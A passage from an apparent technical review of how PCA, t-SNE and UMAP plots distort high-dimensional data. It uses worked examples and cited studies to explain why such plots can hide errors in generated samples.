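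As an example, take patient records with three readings, *a*, *b* and *c*. The readings *a* and *b* each have a variance of 5 and usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 4. The reading *c* has a variance of 4 and no correlation with the others. PCA then finds these components:

| Component | Direction | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (*a* + *b*)/√2 | (5 + 5 + 8)/2 = 9 | 64% |
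| Second | *c* | 4 | 29% |
| Third | (*a* − *b*)/√2 | (5 + 5 − 8)/2 = 1 | 7% |

A plot of the first two components keeps 13/14 (93%) of the variance. It omits only the difference between *a* and *b*, which varies little because the two readings nearly always move together.

### A difference that the plot leaves out

Suppose the real patients fall into two groups, one with *a* a little higher than *b* and the other with *a* a little lower. On the third component, the groups form narrow bumps centred at +0.98 and −0.98, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A generative model has learned the right averages, variances and covariances, but not the two groups. Its patients form a single Gaussian bump around zero on the third component, with the same overall variance as the real patients, 1. On the first two components, the real and generated patients have identical distributions.

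An overlay plot, which shows both sets in different colours, would show two perfectly mixed clouds. Yet about 38% of the generated patients would be of a kind that hardly exists, because they lie between −0.5 and 0.5 on the third component, where fewer than 1% of the real ones do. The formula behind FID, applied to the three readings, would also give a distance of exactly zero, since the averages and covariances match.

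Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate the same weakness with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a combination of several Gaussian clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. PCA depends only on the covariance matrix, so it captures all the structure of the single cloud, but its components do not distinguish that cloud from the dinosaur.

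In the patient example, a plot of the first component against the third would reveal the problem. The real patients would form two stripes, and many generated ones would lie between them. Three components give only three such plots, but the 768 components of the Wikipedia vectors give 294,528. People usually look at the first few, but a model's mistakes may not lie in the directions where the real data vary most. A difference can also depend on three or more components together, so that no plot of two components shows it.

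### How much variance two components keep

The 93% in the example is far higher than most plots of complex data achieve. De Bodt and colleagues report these shares for four datasets:

| Items | Number of items | Values per item in the PCA | Variance kept by two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 485,859 | 768 | 6.6% |
| Human genotypes | 3,450 | 53,999 | 5.8% |
| Mouse brain cells | 23,822 | 50 | 49.1% |
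| Cells from brain organoids | 20,272 | 50 | 48.9% |

The genotypes record differences from a reference genome at about 54,000 places in a person's DNA. Organoids are small pieces of lab-grown tissue. The two figures for cells, which are much higher than the others, overstate what the plots keep. The researchers first selected the 3,000 most variable genes for the mouse cells and 1,000 for the organoids, then used PCA to reduce these to 50 components. Those components kept 62.6% and 60.2% of the selected genes' variance. The two-dimensional plots kept about half of that, or about 31% and 29% of the selected genes' variance.

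A plot can be useful even if it keeps a low share of the variance. With 3,450 genotypes there can be at most 3,449 components, and if all of them had equal variance, two would keep only 0.06%. The genotype plot keeps 5.8%, about a hundred times as much. It also makes geographical sense. People of African, South Asian, East Asian and European ancestry are at its extremes, and many Central and South Americans are in between, in keeping with their mixed ancestry. The Wikipedia plot kept slightly more of the variance, but de Bodt and colleagues found no useful structure in it.

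A high share of explained variance can be equally misleading. If a hospital records the same heart rate with five devices, the five columns together have five times the variance of one column along a single direction. PCA then gives heart rate more weight, and the explained variance may rise, although the plot contains no new information about the patients. Peng and colleagues observe that datasets tend to gain redundant variables as they gain dimensions, and that PCA's variance then becomes concentrated in a few components.

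Explained variance also doesn't measure whether neighbours stay together. In all four of de Bodt and colleagues' datasets, an average of at most 4% of an item's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest in the PCA plot.

### Groups on top of one another

Projection onto the first two principal components can bring distant points together, but it can't move points further apart. If *d* is the true distance between two items and *s* is their distance in the plot, then *s* ≤ *d*, provided both axes use the same scale.

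A gap in a PCA plot is therefore stronger evidence of a difference than an overlap is of a match. If the generated items form a cloud well away from the real ones, the two sets are at least that far apart in the full data, and the model has made a real mistake. If the clouds overlap, the two sets may match, or they may be far apart in a direction that the plot omits. In the genotype data, one group of people overlapped with others in the two-dimensional plot but was separate from them on the third component. De Bodt and colleagues recommend plotting further pairs of components for this reason.

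### Horseshoes and waves

PCA can also produce shapes that are easy to misinterpret. The best-known is the horseshoe, which appears when items lie along a gradient, such as soils from acidic to alkaline. The points form an arch, often with its ends bent inwards, instead of the expected line.

*Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* (Morton, Toran et al., 2017) explains this with an artificial table of bacteria. Each sample contains ten species in equal shares. The second sample replaces one of the first sample's species with a new one, the third replaces another, and so on along the gradient. The first sample is 0.14 away from the second and 0.32 from the sixth. The eleventh shares no species with the first and is 0.45 away. The distance stops growing there, so the 21st sample, which also shares no species with the first, is 0.45 away too.

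The first, 11th and 21st samples therefore form an equilateral triangle, although the 11th lies halfway along the gradient between the other two. Adding the 31st sample turns the triangle into a pyramid. The gradient curves in the full data, and PCA flattens it into a horseshoe.

The same shape appears in politics. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives by their votes on 669 roll calls in 2005. The distance *d* between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. Diaconis and colleagues assumed that *d* is most meaningful for members with similar views, so they replaced it with 1 − e^(−*d*), which compresses long distances more than short ones. For example, a distance of 1 is ten times as long as a distance of 0.1 before the change, but only 6.6 times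 as long after it. Multidimensional scaling then produced two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA applied directly to the votes gave a similar picture.

They also proved why this happens in a simplified model where politicians stand at equal intervals on a line from left to right. Multidimensional scaling would recover the straight line if all the distances were exact, but the line bends when the long distances are compressed. The order of the points along the curve still matches political position, although in the real data the most extreme politicians were not quite at the tips.

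Researchers disagree about whether to call the horseshoe an artefact. Morton and colleagues say it is not one, because it can reveal a real gradient. They found a gradient in 88 soil samples that differed in acidity, and another in the skin bacteria of 120 dead mice over about eight weeks of decay. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* says that the shape is unlikely to reflect a real effect and attributes it to distance measures that reach their maximum once samples have nothing in common. The two positions are compatible, since both accept this cause and such measures can make a real gradient look curved.

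This matters most on the second axis, where the bend usually puts samples from the middle of the gradient at one end and samples from both extremes at the other. A reader might mistake this pattern for a second influence, such as a nutrient that is plentiful in neutral soil and scarce elsewhere. The bend can also hide a real second influence. Morton and colleagues removed the bend with a distance measure that keeps growing along the gradient, but they first had to sort the samples by acidity or time. Their experiment supports the explanation, but the method is little help to someone who does not yet know what the gradient is.

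Time series have a related problem. Dyer and Kording describe work by Shinn (2023) in which PCA produces wave-shaped components from signals that change smoothly and begin at different times, even if none of the signals oscillates. A researcher who applies PCA to smooth readings from intensive-care patients could therefore find a rhythm that no patient has. In genetics, populations tend to become gradually less alike with distance, which is enough to create periodic patterns in maps of the components. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, warn that these patterns obscure the traces of actual migrations.

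Such shapes are a weak test of generated data. A model of soil bacteria that has learned only the gradual change in species could reproduce the horseshoe and still get many combinations of species wrong.

### The choice of units

PCA compares variances, which depend on units. Suppose adults' heights have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and their weights have a standard deviation of 15 kilograms. The variances are 0.01 and 225, so weight accounts for more than 99.9% of the total, and the first component is almost entirely weight. If the same heights are measured in millimetres, their variance is 10,000, or 98% of the total, and the first component is mostly height.

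The usual remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation, which gives all variables a variance of 1. This makes sense when the variables have unrelated units, as heart rate and body temperature do. It is less clearly right for gene expression, because a gene whose readings are almost entirely measurement noise then gets as much weight as one that distinguishes two cell types. Researchers therefore often select genes and transform the counts before applying PCA, and each of these decisions can change the plot. An overlay plot is hard to interpret if its makers do not report how they scaled the data.

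### What PCA does well

PCA's simplicity also gives it advantages over more flexible methods. It is a fixed linear map, so the same data always give the same plot, apart from mirror images and rare ties between eigenvalues. It can also place new items without moving the old ones. A researcher can calculate the components from real data alone and project the output of ten generative models onto them. All ten plots will have the same axes, so any visible difference between them comes from the models' output.

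The axes also have a definite meaning, because each is a weighted sum of the original variables and readers can inspect the weights. If generated patients lie too far to the right in the example with three readings, a doctor can see that *a* and *b* are too high. De Bodt and colleagues recommend labelling each axis with its share of the variance, which at least shows readers how much the plot leaves out. The oldest two-dimensional PCA plot they found, from 1960, shows shell measurements from 48 turtles. It has so few variables that a reader can relate the plot to the actual animals.

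Outliers are often easy to see in a PCA plot, whereas t-SNE does not reliably keep them apart. An item with extreme values lies far from the others, and it can add enough variance to pull a component towards itself. In a set of 100 items, one that lies 30 units from the centre adds about 9 to the variance in its direction, as much as the first component in the patient example. This helps researchers find broken sensors and failed samples, but one faulty record may also take over an axis that would otherwise have shown something about the other 99.

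Some outliers still escape notice. A generated patient with a value of 5 on the third component is five standard deviations from the average, but could sit in the middle of the plot. Measuring how far each item lies from the plane of the plot can reveal such outliers. This distance is the square root of the summed squares of all the omitted coordinates, so it is easy to calculate even when hundreds are omitted.

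Researchers also use PCA to remove noise before they apply t-SNE or UMAP. De Bodt and colleagues, for example, reduced their cell data to 50 components, which discarded 37% of the selected genes' variance for the mouse cells and 40% for the organoids. Much of that variance may have been noise, but if a generative model's errors lay only in the discarded components, no later plot could show them.

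## How t-SNE draws its plots and what it distorts

PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, and de Bodt and colleagues found that it can lose nearly all of an item's nearest neighbours. t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, instead searches for an arrangement of points that keeps each item near its neighbours. People mostly use it to look for clusters. Its plots often separate clusters that overlap in a PCA plot, but they show very little about how large, dense or distinct those clusters are.

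### From distances to affinities

t-SNE first converts the distances in the full data into affinities. If *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between items *i* and *j*, the affinity of *i* for *j* is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every item except *i*. The affinities of *i* therefore add up to 1. They follow a bell curve centred on *i*, and σᵢ is the width of that curve.

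Suppose an item has only three others around it, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. With a width of 1, its affinities for them are 81%, 18% and 1%. With a width of 2, the affinities are 49%, 33% and 18%.

The user does not set these widths directly but chooses a perplexity, and the program searches for the width at each item that produces it. (Language models have a score of the same name, which has nothing to do with this setting.) The perplexity of item *i* is 2^*H*, where

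*H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*).

If an item divides its affinity equally among 30 others, its perplexity is 30, so the setting is roughly a number of neighbours. In the example with three others, the perplexity is 1.7 at a width of 1 and 2.8 at a width of 2. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. Every item gets the same perplexity, so items in dense regions have narrow curves and isolated items have wide ones.

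Affinities can be one-sided. An isolated item has a high affinity for the nearest members of a distant cluster, but they have closer neighbours and almost no affinity for it. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of items *n*:

*p*ᵢⱼ = [*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)] / 2*n*.

Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this step because of outliers. With a single width for all the data, an outlier's affinities would be close to zero, so its position in the plot would hardly affect the result. Averaging ensures that each item's affinities add up to at least 1/(2*n*), half the average item's total.

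### Arranging the points

The program then places one point per item in the plane, at first in random positions very close together, and calculates affinities between the points with a different formula:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *r*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + *r*ₖₗ²)⁻¹.

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two points in the plot, and the sum runs over all pairs of different points. This curve is a Student *t*-distribution, the source of the "t" in t-SNE. The mismatch between the two sets of affinities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

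Loss = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ).

It would be zero if every *q* equalled its *p*. To reduce it, the program uses gradient descent, which means moving all the points a little in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply, and repeating this many times. If *y*ᵢ is the position of point *i*, the gradient for that point is

4 Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *q*ᵢⱼ)(*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ) / (1 + *r*ᵢⱼ²).

Each step moves the points against the gradient, so two points move closer together when *p* is greater than *q* and farther apart when *p* is smaller.

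During the first steps, the program also multiplies every *p* by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. The *q* values still add up to 1 and cannot match such large targets, so the descent concentrates on the strongest affinities. Clusters contract into tight clumps, leaving empty space in which they can move past one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. The widely used 2014 version multiplies by 12 for 250 steps.

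The original paper reports a test of t-SNE on 6,000 handwritten digits, after PCA had reduced each digit's 784 pixel values to 30 numbers. The plot separated the ten digits almost perfectly. In a variant that used all 60,000 digits to calculate the affinities, sevens with a crossbar formed a small separate cluster. Labelling each digit by its nearest neighbour produced slightly fewer errors with the positions in the variant's plot (5.13%) than with all 784 pixel values (5.75%).

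### Crowding and the cost of mistakes

SNE, an earlier method by Hinton and Roweis, used a bell curve in the plot as well as in the data, and its clusters tended to merge in the middle because the plane has too little room. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only four. If items are spread evenly through ten dimensions, each has about a thousand moderately distant neighbours for every close one, but the plane has room for only three. Most of the moderately distant points therefore end up too far away in the plot. Each pulls only weakly on the centre, but there are so many that together they pull the clusters into one another.

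The Student curve relieves this because it falls much more slowly than a bell curve. For an affinity half as strong as that of two coinciding points, SNE's bell curve, exp(−*r*²), puts the points 0.83 apart and the Student curve puts them 1 apart. For an affinity 1% as strong, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9. Close neighbours therefore stay close while moderately dissimilar items can sit several times further out, and gaps open between the clusters. These gaps are partly a product of t-SNE's formula, which is designed to stretch moderate distances.

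The loss also treats the two kinds of mistake unequally. A plot can separate true neighbours, or it can put strangers side by side. Because the *p* values and the *q* values both add up to 1, one can rewrite the loss as a sum of terms that are never negative:

*p* log(*p*/*q*) − *p* + *q*.

If two neighbours have *p* = 0.01 and the plot puts them so far apart that *q* = 0.0001, their term in the loss is 0.036. If two unrelated items have *p* = 0.0001 and the plot puts them so close that *q* = 0.01, their term is 0.009. If the smaller value in each case is divided by a hundred, the term for the separated neighbours rises to 0.082, while the term for the false neighbours rises only to 0.010 and can never exceed *q*. The arrangement with the lowest loss may therefore put unrelated items together to avoid splitting a group of true neighbours.

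### When clusters are sure to appear

There are proofs that t-SNE will show the clusters in data if they are distinct enough. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) shows that during early exaggeration the points of each cluster contract exponentially fast towards a small ball. The theorem does not rule out two clusters contracting to the same place, but Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely when the starting positions are random.

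*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) showed that t-SNE makes every cluster visible if the data meet two conditions. A cluster is visible if any two of its points are at most half as far from each other in the plot as from any point outside the cluster. The first condition is that distances within a cluster are nearly equal, as they are in a round cloud with many dimensions. The second is that squared distances between clusters exceed those within them by a factor of 1 + γ log *n*, where *n* is the number of items and γ measures how much the distances within a cluster vary. With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 items, the factor is 1.9, so items in different clusters have to be about 39% further apart than items in the same one.

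For t-SNE to separate round Gaussian clusters in *D* dimensions, their centres need to be only about *D*^¼ apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, while each cluster has a radius of about *D*^½. In 10,000 dimensions, that is a separation of roughly 10 between clusters with a radius of about 100. A random projection onto the plane would need a separation comparable to the radius.

Both proofs describe the plot at the end of early exaggeration, and they mostly assume a multiplier that grows with the number of items instead of the usual 12, though Linderman and Steinerberger's result covers the usual settings up to about 20,000 items. Programs then run hundreds more steps without exaggeration. In Linderman and Steinerberger's test on handwritten digits, these steps mostly rearranged clusters that had already formed. But *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) reports large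 changes after early exaggeration in experiments with points on high-dimensional spheres, so for some data the guarantee may not hold for the finished plot.

Clusters in real data can also fail to meet these conditions. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Yang, Chen and Corander, which found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show at any perplexity.

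A bigger limitation is that the guarantee only covers one direction, that distinct clusters in the data produce clusters in the plot. Someone looking at a plot needs to know the converse, whether clusters in the plot correspond to distinct clusters in the data.

### The same plot from much weaker clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that this reverse reasoning fails for the strength of clusters. Their proof uses a property that Lee and Verleysen had studied earlier, that adding the same constant *C* to all the squared distances leaves the plot unchanged. In the formula for *p*(*j*|*i*), the constant multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²), so this factor cancels. The affinities at each width are therefore unchanged, so the search for the right perplexity gives the same widths, and every later step is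 identical.

In this example, the squared distance is 1 between items in the same cluster and 9 between items in two different clusters, and we add 100 to both. The table includes the silhouette score, a common measure of how distinct clusters are. For each item, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfectly distinct clusters and 0 means no separation.

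| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
| Distance between clusters ÷ distance within | 3.00 | 1.04 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

In the original data, items in different clusters are three times as far apart as items in the same cluster, but in the altered data they are only 4% further apart. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets are identical.

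Data like the altered set can exist. One can construct it by giving each item an extra dimension of its own, in which that item has the value √50 and all others have 0. This adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between any two items. Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that for any dataset with distinct clusters, there is another that has the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes.

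They call such a set an impostor and built one for a well-known collection of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 values after preprocessing. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and calculated positions that fit the new distances. The plots of the real cells and the impostor were practically indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were far weaker.

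The impostor keeps the order of the distances. Every cell has the same nearest neighbour as before, the same second-nearest and so on, and a tree that groups the cells by similarity has the same branches. Its plot therefore correctly shows which cells are most alike, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the differences between clusters are large or tiny.

The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all distances are nearly equal, as they tend to be in high-dimensional data. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes led to strikingly different plots. In theory, arbitrarily small changes of this kind can produce any plot that t-SNE can make of 200 points.

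Li and Mossel prove that if points are exactly equidistant, the plot with the lowest possible loss has all of them in the same spot. They also prove that for random points on a sphere with very many dimensions, if all the points have the same fixed width, the best plot has nearly all of them in one tiny ball. Setting the widths by perplexity avoids this in practice, but it does so by magnifying whatever small differences exist.

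Many people run PCA before t-SNE. PCA discards some of the added dimensions, so the invariance is no longer exact, but the problem remains. In a test with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still produced similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores.

### When the constant is noise

Bergam and colleagues add, however, that the same invariance may help filter out noise. If a measuring device adds independent errors with variance *s*² to each of *D* values, the squared distance between any two items grows by about 2*Ds*². With many dimensions, this increase is almost the same for every pair, so it acts like the constant *C* and has little effect on the plot. In one of their experiments, two Gaussian clusters looked much the same in plots of 250-dimensional and 4,000-dimensional data, although in 4,000 dimensions the distances within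 and between the clusters had become nearly equal.

This is a strong defence in some fields. Much of the variation in single-cell data is measurement noise, so an analyst may want a plot of the cells as they would look without it. The two groups in the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions were also real, and it is useful to see them even though the distances barely differed. Calling the effect "exaggeration" is slightly unfair in these cases. But if the constant comes from real differences between individual items, the plot hides how much they vary. t-SNE produces the same picture in both cases, so the analyst has to use knowledge of the measurements to decide which one applies.

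### One added point

Bergam and colleagues could also ruin a t-SNE plot by adding a single point, which is easier than changing all the distances. They drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed them as two clear groups. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed.

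This happens because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud is closer to each item than the items are to one another. If every coordinate has a variance of 1, the squared distance is about 4,000 between two items in the same cluster but about 2,000 between an item and the cluster's centre. The added point lay midway between the centres of two clusters that were not very far apart, so it became the nearest neighbour of most items. Their affinity went to the added point instead of to members of their own cluster. The effect is strongest at low perplexities. At a perplexity of 1, all the affinity goes to the added point, and Bergam and colleagues prove that clustered and unclustered data can become indistinguishable.

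They had similar success with real data, although they had to add more points. Their example was a set of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, with each article represented by a feature vector of 1,024 entries. Adding 220 points near averages of the articles roughly halved the silhouette score of the topics in the plot.

These were deliberate attacks, and few real datasets contain an item at their exact average. Generated data might be more vulnerable, because a model that averages its training items, as in the example of the blurred sevens, produces samples near the centre of a cloud. t-SNE has no fixed axes onto which it could project these samples, so it includes them in the same calculation as the real items, and a handful of them could rearrange the real items' points.

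### Outliers

Distant outliers have almost the opposite effect. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 of them to the news articles, the five topics remained as clear as before in the plot, but the outliers didn't look like outliers.

The cancelling constant explains this as well, because it also cancels when subtracted from a single item's squared distances. Suppose one patient record is extremely unusual, with squared distances of at least 1,000,000 to all the others. Subtracting 999,999 from each would not change that record's affinities. It still divides its affinity among about 30 "neighbours", and the averaging step, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced to give outliers a definite position, guarantees it at least half the total of an ordinary item. This guarantee also prevents its point from being remote in the plot, because its *q* values would then be almost zero and the mismatch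 would pull it back towards the other points.

Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how far from the other points an outlier can appear in a t-SNE plot. They divide the width of the empty band between the outlier and the other points by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1. In a finished plot of a large dataset, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In their experiments, it seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points.

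Bergam and colleagues tested this on card payments. They plotted 5,050 transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, from a dataset of 284,807 that included 492 frauds. Each transaction had 30 values. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary payments, while t-SNE mixed them in. This is a single dataset, and PCA would have missed frauds that differed only in a direction with little variance. Still, the theorem applies to all data, so a t-SNE plot without visible outliers is no evidence that the data has none. This makes t-SNE unsuitable for checking generated patient records for impossible values.

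### Cluster size, gaps and density

In most scatter plots, a wide cluster means that its items vary a lot, and a wide gap between clusters means that the clusters differ a lot. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested whether t-SNE plots can be read the same way, using small artificial datasets whose true shape they knew.

"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" gives an example with two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, which t-SNE draws at about the same size. This happens because when all the distances in a cluster are ten times as long, t-SNE makes the bell curves there ten times as wide, so the affinities stay the same. t-SNE also evens out density by expanding dense clusters and contracting sparse ones. If one generative model produced ten nearly identical patients and another produced ten who varied realistically, separate t-SNE plots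 of the two sets could look equally varied.

Gaps between clusters are hardly more informative. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the plot showed the difference, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing correctly. The affinities contain almost no information about long distances. At a width of 1, an item 10 units away has a weight of about 10⁻²² before normalisation, and an item 50 units away about 10⁻⁵⁴³. Both are effectively zero, so the loss does not reflect which gap is wider in the data.

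Even the presence of a gap between clusters can be misleading. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) describes a test with 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds. The points were already two-dimensional, so a plot could have copied them exactly. t-SNE instead either moved points from the overlap to the edges of the clusters, which made the clusters look tighter and more distinct than they were, or broke the data into many small false clusters. The paper traces the first effect to a jump in an item's best position in the plot, which leaps across at the midpoint as the item moves gradually from one cloud to the other. A reader checking whether a model had blurred two groups together would look for items between them, but t-SNE may place those items on one side or the other.

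### How perplexity changes the picture

Low perplexities tend to fragment the plot. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to show dramatic clusters, because with so few neighbours, chance differences in distance decide which points stick together. At 30, the points were spread out evenly, which fairly represents a high-dimensional cloud whose points are all about equally far apart.

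A perplexity that is too high merges real groups. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) tested a range of perplexities on a dataset with three labelled classes. At a perplexity of 2, all of the affinity was between items of the same class, but each class broke up into many small clusters. At 68, the three classes were well-separated clusters. At 149, only 37% of the affinity was between items of the same class, and the classes mixed in the plot.

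In that example the labels showed which plot was best. People usually use t-SNE when they have no labels, and then they may prefer the plot with the clearest clusters. For random noise, that would be the plot at a perplexity of 2. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend looking at several perplexities. A structure that appears at only one of them is suspect, but agreement between plots doesn't prove that a structure is real, because the impostor datasets produce plots that match those of their originals at every perplexity.

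### How the starting positions change the picture

Gradient descent stops when no small movement of the points lowers the loss, which can happen at many different arrangements. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledged that plots could differ from run to run, but found that their quality varied little. Haridas and Murray argue that, for data with perfect rotational symmetry, the gradient is zero at infinitely many different arrangements, including some with torn shapes and false clusters. Their result depends on two conjectures they have not yet proved, and gradient descent would not necessarily settle at such an arrangement. They also observe that a plot with a lower loss can show the clusters less well, so running t-SNE several times and keeping the plot with the lowest loss is not a reliable way to get a good plot.

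In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) ran t-SNE twice with the same settings on 7,000 points from a circle with a tiny amount of noise. It produced a tangled knot from random starting positions and a circle when the starting positions came from a PCA plot. t-SNE's gradient descent pulls close neighbours together but is hardly affected by the overall arrangement, so it doesn't uncross two stretches of the circle once they have crossed. Linderman and Steinerberger had earlier seen the same tangling with a straight line.

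Kobak and Linderman repeated the comparison on three collections of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. They measured how well distances in the plot correlated with distances in the full data. They also plotted random subsets of the cells and measured how well the cells' coordinates correlated with their coordinates in the plot of the whole collection.

| Cells | Distances, random start | Distances, PCA start | Repeatability, random start | Repeatability, PCA start |
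|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bone marrow | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Human T cells | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Mouse cell atlas | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

Starting from PCA improved every figure and adds almost no computation, so there is little reason to start from random positions. However, the overall layout then comes largely from PCA, and t-SNE mainly rearranges the details. A repeatable plot can still be inaccurate. For the mouse cell atlas, the PCA start gave nearly the same layout each time, but the distances in it had a correlation of only 0.28 with the real ones.

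## How UMAP differs from t-SNE and what it distorts

UMAP is the main alternative to t-SNE, and its plots usually show tighter clusters with more empty space between them. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives the method from algebraic topology, but in practice it works by drawing a network. The program links each item to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in the plane by pulling linked points together and pushing other points apart. Later work traced the tight clusters to a shortcut in this second step.

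### Building the network

The first stage has four steps:

1. Find the *k* nearest neighbours of each item in the full data. The default is 15.
2. Give the link from item *i* to its neighbour *j* the weight *w*(*i*→*j*) = exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ), where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them and ρᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour.
3. Choose σᵢ so that the item's *k* weights add up to log₂ *k*, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours.
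4. Combine the two directions: *w*ᵢⱼ = *w*(*i*→*j*) + *w*(*j*→*i*) − *w*(*i*→*j*) *w*(*j*→*i*). If each weight is the probability that a link exists, this is the probability that at least one of the two does.

Suppose *k* is 4 and an item's neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weights must add up to log₂ 4 = 2, which makes them 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would give the same weights, and so would 101, 102, 103 and 104, although the furthest neighbour is then only 3% further away than the nearest.

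McInnes and colleagues justify this scaling by assuming that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, though they concede that real data rarely are. Under this assumption, items look sparse only where distance is measured on the wrong scale, so UMAP corrects this by giving each item its own scale.

### Laying out the network

UMAP usually starts from positions calculated from the eigenvectors of the network, not from random ones. The similarity of two points at a distance *r* in the plot is

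*v*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *a r*^(2*b*)).

The program fits *a* and *b* to a curve that stays at 1 up to a distance called min_dist and then decays exponentially. At the default settings, *a* is about 1.6 and *b* about 0.9. If both were 1, the fitted curve would be t-SNE's Student curve.

The stated objective is the cross-entropy between the two sets of values:

Loss = −Σ [*w*ᵢⱼ log *v*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *w*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − *v*ᵢⱼ)].

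The first part pulls linked points together and the second pushes points apart. Each pair's contribution is lowest when *v* equals *w*. Similarities in t-SNE must add up to 1 over all pairs, but those in UMAP don't have to.

A set of 70,000 digits has 2.45 billion pairs, and in nearly all of them the two points only repel each other. UMAP uses negative sampling to avoid calculating all these forces. On each pass through the network, it selects links with a probability equal to their weight and moves the two ends of each one together. It then pushes one end away from five points chosen at random. McInnes and colleagues reported that UMAP took 87 seconds for the 70,000 digits, compared with 1,450 for a widely used t-SNE program. That advantage has since shrunk, and *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020) describes modern versions of the two methods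 as comparable in speed.

### The two main settings

The number of neighbours, *k*, is called n_neighbors in the software and plays much the same role as perplexity in t-SNE. Low values bring out fine detail but can break the network into many unconnected pieces. High values show broad shapes and average out the detail.

Using few neighbours can also make UMAP show structure that arose by chance. McInnes and colleagues applied UMAP with this setting to random points spread evenly through a cube, and the plots showed patterns that the underlying distribution does not have. They compare this to people seeing constellations in the stars, and advise particular care with small, noisy datasets. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, got separate groups from 100 points drawn from a single Gaussian distribution. Rerunning UMAP does not always reveal that such patterns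 are false. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud in which UMAP drew false dense and sparse patches that hardly changed over 1,000 runs.

The other setting, min_dist, controls how closely points can be packed in the plot. It doesn't affect the network, so changing it makes the same clusters look compact or loose using the same information about the data. McInnes and colleagues call min_dist essentially aesthetic.

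### The loss that UMAP actually minimises

Negative sampling looks like a harmless way to save time, but it changes the result. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated its average effect. The attraction between two linked points has the intended weight, *w*ᵢⱼ. The repulsion should have the weight 1 − *w*ᵢⱼ, which is 1 for nearly all pairs, but its actual weight is about

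(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)*m* / 2*n*,

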